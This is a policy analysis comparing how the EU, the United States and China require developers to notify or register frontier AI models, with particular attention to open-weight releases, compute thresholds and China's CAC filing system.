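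The FRONTIER Act adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. This approach and the EU rule can lead to opposite results. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the American threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the company does not become a developer under the EU rule.

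The bill doesn't make clear whether the compute used to train a model counts toward the total of someone else who modifies it. If it does, a student who fine-tunes a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model for ten minutes has arguably trained a frontier model. If it doesn't, a company could stay below the threshold by building on other people's weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modification, which might settle the student's case.

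Most fine-tuning falls far below every threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another 10 billion tokens, a large job for a small team, takes 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹), or about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the original training compute, so the total stays at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modifier has no duties under any of these rules, even if the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals or taught it to write malicious software.

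Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", is harder to classify. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens generated by K3, and K3 took 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The student's classification depends on which compute the law counts.

| Costs included | Total | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | None |
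| Also K3's work in writing the text | 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP | The lower EU line |
| Also K3's own training | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Both EU lines |

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads the EU rules as including the original model's compute for distilled and compressed versions. The FRONTIER Act does not mention teacher models, so an American official would probably look only at the first row. A student of this size would be weaker than K3, but small models catch up fast. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. A threshold set to catch today's strongest model can therefore miss an equally capable one trained next year for much less.

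### How many open-weight models are affected

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. It classes a model as large-scale above 10²³ FLOP, the same figure as the lower EU threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* states that its coverage depends on what developers make public, and its charts show only models for which it has a compute estimate. Any count of open-weight models above a threshold is therefore a minimum. The undercount is probably largest among the most popular releasers, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all withheld their compute figures in the 2025 transparency index.

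Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is above both EU compute thresholds. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters at once and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used less than a tenth of that compute and falls between the two thresholds, but it did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. An authority that relied on compute alone would have been notified about Llama 3.1 405B but not about DeepSeek-V3.

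An American rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP would cover few open-weight models, and perhaps none if K3's ratio of data to parameters resembles DeepSeek-V3's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law. The EU's higher threshold is the more useful of the two for a legislature concerned mainly with open weights, because the strongest open models are near or past it.

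### Foreign, anonymous and non-commercial releasers

EU duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Moonshot would therefore need a representative for K3 if the estimate above is right. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a Beijing company whose weights Americans download.

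Enforcement is harder against foreign developers. The Commission can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it, and can fine the developer. A company with European customers has reason to comply, but one that only posts free weights could ignore the fine. The American laws offer no obvious other party to hold responsible when a foreign developer is out of reach. CSIS notes that the New York and California laws bind only developers, whereas a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 also placed duties on companies that provide computing power.

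The EU treats non-commercial releasers unevenly. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares a model as a hobby may have no duties. But a company that publishes weights for research use only faces more duties than one that permits every use. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify for the open-source exemption. A free model also doesn't qualify if its developer charges for technical support. The rule favours open releases, but it can burden a releaser who restricts use to limit misuse.

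Anonymous releasers mostly modify existing models, because training a large model from scratch is expensive and hard to hide. Suppose a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost about $14 million, and with 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. The fine-tuning job described above costs about $3,000, which a person could pay from a private account before uploading the result under an invented name. Under EU law, a natural person can be a developer, but this person's fine-tuning would fall far below the one-third threshold.

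### Will only the well-behaved file?

Critics object that registration will miss dangerous developers because only honest ones will file. Hadfield and colleagues reply that evading such a light duty attracts attention. Their reply is most convincing for the largest developers, which are few and well known. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of companies in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier at roughly five. Evasion by a large developer is even easier to notice when it releases open weights, because the model itself is public.

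A foreign releaser could still report a figure just below 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it because their own estimates for a model like K3 vary by a factor of four or more. The EU's power to designate a model by capability is valuable here because, unlike a regulator limited to a compute threshold, the Commission can test the weights and act on the results, whatever the developer reports.

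The objection is strongest for people who modify models, but most of them would have no duty to file. Someone who strips the safeguards from K3 and uploads the result under a new name would not have to file in the EU. They would not have to file under the FRONTIER Act either, unless K3's compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and officials decide to attribute that compute to the modifier. Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover this person would also cover thousands of harmless hobbyists, and people with something to hide would still be the least likely to file.

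## When notice is due and what the authority may do with it

A developer may have to file a notice months before it releases a model, on the day of release, or only after something has gone wrong. Nobody can recall published weights, so an official who wants to prevent an open release has to hear about it before the upload. How useful a notification duty is therefore depends on when the notice is due, who receives it, what it contains, and whether the recipient can delay the release.

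As of early December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the EU requires anyone to tell an authority that they are about to publish a model's weights. The EU comes closest, because developers of the largest models must report them there while still training them, often long before anyone can download them. But the report concerns the model's training compute and need not mention a plan to publish.

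### The reporting order of 2023

The United States once required companies to report models they were still building. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. The reporting rule covered any company that was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of their safety tests, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights. They did not have to say whether they planned to publish the weights.

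In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. A company would have declared any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that planned in March to start training in August would have declared the run in April, so the bureau could have had its answers before training began. No American duty now in force gives the government notice that early. However, the bureau could not have used the filing to delay a release.

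President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never made the rule final.

The 2023 order had left the question of open weights to NTIA. In its 2024 report, NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on what open-weight models can do, compare it with risk thresholds set in advance, and be ready to restrict access if a model crossed them. This approach depended on a steady supply of evidence. Six months later, the order's revocation removed the government's only compulsory source, and officials had to rely on public tests and whatever developers chose to tell them.

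### From voluntary review to something like a licence

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the return of federal interest to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose skill at cyberattacks exceeded anything seen before. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and focused on overriding state AI laws. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax, and the administration issued a framework for conducting them in August.

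The reviews soon became less voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing them as a licensing system in all but name. The administration had not published the framework, and Conner lists the choice of models among the questions it left open. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

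Press reports in August said that the review exempted American open-weight models. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the wording. If the reports are right, Amazon could publish the weights of a successor to Ergo without a review, while a company that offered an equally capable model only through its own service would be expected to submit to one. If the purpose is to catch dangerous capabilities in time, the exemption covers the wrong models, since the second company could still correct its model after release. A likely reason for the exemption is competition with Chinese releasers, whom a voluntary American review does not bind. With the exemption, open-weight models from both countries would reach the public without the main federal check.

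An unpublished procedure also works badly as a notification duty, because a small developer can't tell when to give notice or what to send, and researchers can't find out afterwards which models the government examined. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has since also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor may well learn of a planned release, but hiring one does not commit a developer to telling the government about it.

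### The FRONTIER Act and its forerunner

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required developers to publish safety reports before deploying a model and to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Developers would not have needed the government's approval before deployment (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). CAISI would also have run a voluntary testing programme.

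The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the draft's audit and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. Others objected to a clause that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this clause could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that passing it with this clause would do more harm than good.

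Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under that text, a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a frontier model that is new or substantially modified. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly includes posting the weights. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer could give CAISI an early copy without publishing a report.

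Under the July text, publishing a model's weights can alone be a substantial modification if doing so requires a new risk assessment. A company that offers a model through its own service in March and publishes the weights in June could therefore have to file one report by the March launch and a second by the June upload.

The company could argue that it owes only one report. Under the bill, a large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If the company's March assessment had already assumed that the weights would become public, the company could say that nothing needed reassessing in June. The Commerce Department could rule out this argument when it writes its criteria for substantial modifications, for example by treating every first publication of weights as substantial.

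Even then, the developer could publish the second report in the same minute as the weights. It posts the report on its own website and must send officials the full text only if it has blacked out part of the public version. The bill makes an exception for deployments kept confidential for security reasons, for which the developer sends the report to the department first and publishes it later.

The bill is much stricter about stolen weights. If someone copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The bill requires no such report when the developer deliberately uploads the same weights, although anyone can then download the model. Deliberate publication differs in important ways, since the developer has had the chance to test the model and weigh the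 benefits of openness. But an official who worries about who can run the model would want to know about both events.

### What the department could do with the information

The July text would create a public register, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the first federal registry of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must file a statement listing its business names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer pays a fee and renews the statement each year. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and the penalty for doing so is $10,000 a day.

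The text gives the department no ground to refuse a complete statement, even though the requirement sounds like a licence. The register also would not show which models a company has built or which of them are open. A developer must renew early if it transfers ownership of a frontier model, but publishing the weights would not usually trigger this, because the developer usually keeps ownership and gives others permission to use them. The register could therefore list a company for years without showing that it had published its most capable model.

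A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

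One provisional and one final order, issued back to back, could delay a release by 135 days. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws that the model had learned to exploit. But the delay is longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed model in early December, so another releaser might publish an equally capable model before the orders expired.

To use this power before the weights are public, the Secretary needs to know what a developer has built. Under the July text, how much the Secretary would learn depends on the developer's tier. Very large developers must hire a licensed outside verifier, who would report at least every six months and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers must send a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer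 in the lowest tier has to do neither, even if it spends heavily and gives its weights away. The department could first learn about such a developer's model from the public announcement, unless an incident or an informant alerted it earlier.

The department would also need staff who can interpret the reports it receives, because an official without experts could hardly write the finding that an emergency order requires. The July text assigns the work to an Under Secretary for AI Security, a post it creates in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* takes its title from this weakness.

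Trahan has since changed the bill. Her office summarised the new version on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets a national minimum and covers a new kind of catastrophic risk, from AI systems that improve themselves. States could keep stronger laws, whereas the July version would have barred them from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December. The revision may also alter the July clauses on weights, registration and emergency orders.

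### Bills that make release depend on the government

Two other proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and this approval would be a licence in the sense used here. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

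The MONITOR Act and the July FRONTIER Act differ most when officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act requires approval before a model is published, so an overworked regulator delays harmless releases. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model goes out unless the Secretary intervenes, so an overworked regulator misses dangerous ones. If a dangerous model's weights are open, its release can't be undone. Delays also do harm, particularly to researchers and small businesses that depend on free models and have no influence over the approval queue.

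The SAFE AI Act would let the government learn the most about a model before publication, because government evaluators would not have to wait for a filing. But they would work inside companies that American law can reach, which would exclude Moonshot's offices in Beijing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, a long delay given that Moonshot published the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro in less than four months.

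### What the states record

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) examines three state laws. California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. California keeps no official list of the models. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The office also receives reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

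Some releases of weights may not trigger any of these duties. SB 53 defines deployment in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act, so a developer that first offers its model as a download must publish a report by the time of that release. But SB 53 does not list releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. If a company has sold access to a model for six months and then publishes the same files unchanged, it can argue that the model is neither new nor substantially modified. The state might disagree, and the wording of the law does not settle the question.

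New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement of their identity and ownership with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has already opened registration. Illinois also collects company details, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits. If Amazon had trained the model Ergo with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, both states' records would list the company but not the model. Someone could learn about Ergo from the transparency report that each state requires, but only if they knew which company's website to search.

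California may soon have more power to act on what it learns. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns, and Hashim and colleagues report that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to take up the recommendations with the legislature in January. For now, the state can fine a developer that publishes no report, but SB 53 does not let it delay a model's release while officials read one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to influence AI governance nationally and abroad.

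### The two-week notice in the EU

The EU AI Act ties the notice deadline to a model's training instead of its release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criterion for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. For most developers, that means passing the compute threshold, which they can usually foresee before training ends and often before it starts.

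If Kimi K3 took 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as estimated earlier, it passed the threshold about 38% of the way through, which would be day 35 of a 90-day run at constant speed. Even a developer that failed to foresee the crossing would have to notify the Commission by day 49, leaving 41 days of training, plus time for safety tests and launch preparations, before release. A developer that planned the whole run in advance would owe the notice within two weeks of making that plan.

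The act's preamble explains that early notice lets the Commission's AI Office anticipate a model's arrival on the market. It adds that this is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. No other duty compared here has such a clearly stated reason for its timing.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion, which for most models means a compute estimate. The developer may add arguments that its model does not in fact pose systemic risks. It does not have to give a release date or state whether it will publish the weights. The release date, method of distribution and licence belong in the technical documentation, which the Commission can request.

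A developer can publish a model while the Commission is still reading the notice, because the notice does not start a waiting period. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and, where necessary, request that the developer reduce the model's risks or restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expects to keep selling in Europe therefore has good reason to answer the Commission's questions before releasing a model.

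### Two European lists that people confuse

One of the two public records the act provides for is a list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. This list is the closest European equivalent to a model registry, but it covers only the most powerful models, and the act does not require it to include test results or training details. A downloader could learn from the list that a model belongs to the strictest class, but would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

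The other record, a much larger database, covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing credit. The provider registers itself and its system before putting the system on the market, and describes the system's purpose, its inputs and how it works. The public can see most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

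This database lists AI products, though people often mistake it for a register of foundation models. Suppose a German company builds software that ranks job applicants and bases it on Kimi K3. The company registers the software, but Moonshot, which developed K3, registers nothing in this database. The required fields do not include the name of the underlying model, though the company might mention it in its description. If K3 later turned out to have a serious flaw, an official could not rely on a search of the database to find every product built on it.

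### The duties side by side

The table covers the duties in force, the main bills and the revoked American order. It leaves out incident reports, which are due only after something has gone wrong.

| Duty and status | When notice is due | Who receives it | What it contains | Can the recipient delay release? | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and draft quarterly rule (order revoked 2025, rule never final) | During or before training | Commerce Department | Training plans, security of weights, safety tests | No | Would have revealed a coming model, but not a plan to publish it |
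| US federal review (since August 2026, no statute) | Before release | Federal government | Unpublished | In practice, apparently yes | American open-weight models reportedly exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Before or at deployment | The public; officials get the full text of any redacted report | Uses, restrictions, risk assessments | Only by a separate emergency order | Publishing weights may require a second report |
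| MONITOR Act (bill) | Before release | New Commerce regulator | What the approval process requires | Yes, approval needed | An approval decision would come before publication |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators | Access for testing | Yes | Testing could finish before the upload |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Before or at deployment | The public | Uses and restrictions; risk assessments from large developers | No | Covers a first release by download; unclear for weights published later |
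| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Company filing by large developers; transparency report at deployment | State agency; the public | Ownership details; facts about the model | No | The official record lists companies, not models |
| EU notice for systemic-risk models (in force) | Within two weeks of meeting the criterion or knowing the model will | European Commission | Proof that the model meets the criterion | No waiting period, but separate powers to restrict | Usually arrives before the upload, but need not mention it |
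| EU high-risk database | Before the system reaches the market | Mostly the public | Provider, purpose and workings of the system | No | Covers products built on a model, not the model |

Only two rows describe compulsory filings about models that are in force today, the Californian report and the European notice. The Californian report is written for the public and can appear at the same time as the weights. It may help someone decide whether to download the model, but it gives officials no chance to act first. The European notice usually reaches an authority early enough for it to act before the release, but the notice is about compute. Neither filing duty specifically requires advance notice of a weight release.

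A defender of the EU rule could reply that this distinction is too fine. Once the Commission knows that a large model is in training, it can ask how the developer plans to distribute it, and the developer has to document the answer anyway. This reply is convincing for a new model from a cooperative company, because the Commission could learn nearly as much from one well-timed question as from a special notice.

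The reply works less well when a developer decides to publish a model after giving the original notice. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok 2.5, a model it had offered through its own services the year before. A developer that did the same with a model already notified in Europe would have to update its documentation but not give a new notice. The same gap affects later versions. Because the Commission treats K3.1 Pro as a further stage of K3, the upload on 4 November would not by itself have required a new notice, even though it made more capable weights public.

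Legislatures have so far concentrated on safety frameworks rather than notice of individual releases. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on frontier AI rules that centres on developers adopting and publishing these frameworks, which describe how a company makes its decisions. A framework may well explain how the company weighs the risks of open release, but it doesn't give officials advance notice of a particular upload.

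A legislature could require such notice by changing a few words. The July FRONTIER Act already includes the release of weights as a possible trigger, so an amendment could require developers to send that report to the department a fixed number of days before publication. If Moonshot had been subject to such a rule and had filed on 23 October, the day it launched K3.1 Pro, a 14-day wait would have moved the release of the weights from 4 to 6 November.

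A waiting period puts releasers at a disadvantage if their competitors don't have to observe it. If American releasers must wait 30 days and their Chinese competitors need not, some users will download the Chinese model first. A short wait that applies only to the largest models would reduce this disadvantage, but would also leave officials less time to run their own tests. If the department had no staff to run those tests, the wait would delay every release without making any of them safer.

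## How China's filing system works and how it treats published weights

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required companies to file certain algorithms since 2022. Since 2023 it has also examined chatbots and other generative AI services before they reach the Chinese public, and by the end of October 2026 it had recorded 1,245 of them. Companies file services, so a downloadable model enters the CAC's records only when somebody offers it as a service to the public in China. Only one Chinese rule appears to cover the uploading of a model, and the trade authorities issued it in October 2026.

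### The filing procedures

The oldest procedure is the algorithm filing, which the CAC introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms. These choose what users of a news feed or shopping app see next. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the rule, which requires a provider to file within ten working days of starting its service. The provider reports its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public. A deadline after launch suits a record of existing services better than a system of permits.

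The filing duty covers only services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues from Hugging Face and elsewhere, gives forums, blogs and chat services as examples. A huge model that only a research institute uses therefore does not have to be filed, even though a small model behind a popular chatbot does.

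In January 2023 the CAC extended algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", its term for generated text, images, sound and video. The extension covers both service providers and "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind a service. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as a technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses.

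The generative AI filing is much more demanding than the algorithm filing, although its legal basis is almost the same. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI tells providers to carry out a security assessment and then refers them to the 2022 algorithm filing, which has a form and a ten-day deadline. In practice, the CAC built a second procedure alongside that filing, with its own documents and tests before launch. Chinese lawyers call this "dual filing". One of them told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

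A lighter procedure, local registration, is open to applications that call a model somebody else has already filed. The CAC's local offices handle it.

### One chatbot's route through the system

A Chinese company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot would usually begin with the algorithm filing. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, reconstructed the form from screenshots in the registry's user manual. The company lists every data set it used in training, whether open-source or its own, and gives the source of each. It also states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and uploads a security self-assessment as a PDF. According to *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners, any search and ranking algorithms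 in the product need algorithm filings too.

The generative AI filing goes to the provincial office of the CAC. Bit Wise's sources disagree about whether the company starts this step or waits for officials to ask. The attachments include:

- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions.

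Jernite and colleagues add that the company reports the model's size and architecture, shows that it obtained its data legally, describes how it filtered out harmful material, and gives the ratio of domestic to international data. For the self-assessment, it asks the model sensitive questions and checks whether the answers conform to "core socialist values".

The company then creates test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot themselves. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again, repeating this until it passes. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had handed this testing to outside agencies. Sources also differ on whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing.

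Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing, and the central office later includes it in a national notice. The company can open the chatbot to the public. It must display its filing number and file again if the details change or the service closes. Officials apparently stay in touch with the company after the launch, much as they do with Chinese social media platforms.

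Suppose a travel agency builds a trip planner that sends users' questions to the Hangzhou company's model. The agency registers the planner with its local office, without repeating the tests, and states on the product page which model it uses, with the filing or registration number. A company that has heavily retrained someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi, might instead file the result as its own and display only the new name.

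### How many services have filed

The table's August 2024 count comes from Bit Wise's study. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year, and the 2024 row is the difference between them. The later rows come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC's most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

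| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed 449 filings in the eight months to October 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the volume and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The agency may since have found more testers or made its tests lighter, and the totals fit either explanation. Local registrations, which involve no fresh testing of the model, nearly doubled between February and October 2026 and so cover a growing share of new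 products.

These totals do not measure how many models exist, because one model can support several services, or how many applications fail, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had been filed. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer them to the public. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the capital's share of filed models at 30%, so a single local office handles about that proportion of the cases.

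### What the public sees and what the regulator keeps

The CAC published its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, the algorithm adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du write that an outsider could have guessed this.

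The regulator receives far more, including the names and sources of the data sets and the full self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over their code, although some observers had assumed they do. It is unclear whether officials can use the information they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

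The confidential part of the file would be the most useful part for developers who build on open-weight models. The CAC may well know where the training data for several of the world's most downloaded models came from, but developers outside China who build on those models have no access to that information.

The file is less informative about dangerous capabilities. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials care most about content, and the attachments reflect that. Neither Bit Wise's list nor the account by Jernite and colleagues mentions training compute or tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A government that wanted a registry for those risks could borrow the Chinese procedure but would have to write its own questions.

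### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise quotes two leading scholars who disagree about whether the system works as registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many AI companies no longer need a licence before launching and now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

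The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 had guided companies through the process, and their accounts favour Sheehan's view on public chatbots. They described the algorithm filing as easy and largely a formality, but said the generative AI filing involved repeated tests by the authorities. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. However, the company stays off the market until it passes, which could take a year.

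The generative AI filing is in effect a licence, since the CAC can withhold acceptance and act against services that operate without it. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. They add that officials tend to be more cautious with products that depend on foreign services or infrastructure, which implies considerable discretion. Enforcement against AI products is active. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, though that total covers many kinds of violation.

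Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing well and probably fits local registration. Part of the dispute may therefore come from the word bei'an, which Chinese practitioners use both for a form submitted after launch and for months of testing before it. The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers contradicted one another on several points. Even if the CAC has lightened its tests since then, the generative AI filing is still a licence, though an easier one to get.

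### Would a registry elsewhere harden in the same way?

Opponents of registries in other countries can cite this history as a warning. China began in 2022 with a form that companies submitted after launch, and two years later lawyers were describing rounds of official testing before launch. Sheehan and Du partly anticipated this in December 2022, when they wrote that the registry gave the CAC scaffolding for further demands on companies and recalled how clumsy early controls on the Chinese internet had gradually become effective.

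The change needed very little new law. The rules required companies to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which left officials free to decide later what it should contain. A filing took effect only once the CAC accepted it, so officials could block it as effectively by delaying as by refusing. They also had access to the product before launch, which let them find grounds for objecting. The CAC does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot compare its decisions.

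The company register in the July text of the FRONTIER Act lacks most of these features, because officials could not reject a complete statement. The American model registry that McKernon and colleagues designed is more exposed. It relies on customers to use only registered models, so officials could keep a model off the market by delaying its identifier, without ever rejecting it. China already uses intermediaries in a similar way. Yin and colleagues report that app stores must check the compliance of AI companion services before listing them. A legislature that adopts the customer duty could prevent such delays by making an entry valid once the developer has filled in every field, and letting officials query it afterwards.

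The American experience of 2026 complicates the warning, because the voluntary federal review hardened within months even though the United States had no model registry. Officials who can delay a launch informally do not need a list of models to do so. A published list with fixed fields and a fixed deadline might even restrain them, because a company could show that it had done everything the law required.

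Some changes in China have loosened the rules. The final measures of 2023 were more lenient than the draft, and apps that call a filed model now have an easier route. In spring 2024 the authorities also relaxed their separate reviews of data exports, partly because they could not keep up with the applications. The worry that filing rules will harden is well founded where officials decide when a filing counts, but much weaker where the statute decides.

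### Does uploading weights require a filing?

On the most natural reading of the rules, publishing a model's weights does not require a filing. Article 17 applies to providers of generative AI services, and the same measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in China. A company that only uploads files to a model hub does not run a chatbot, so it has no test account to give officials.

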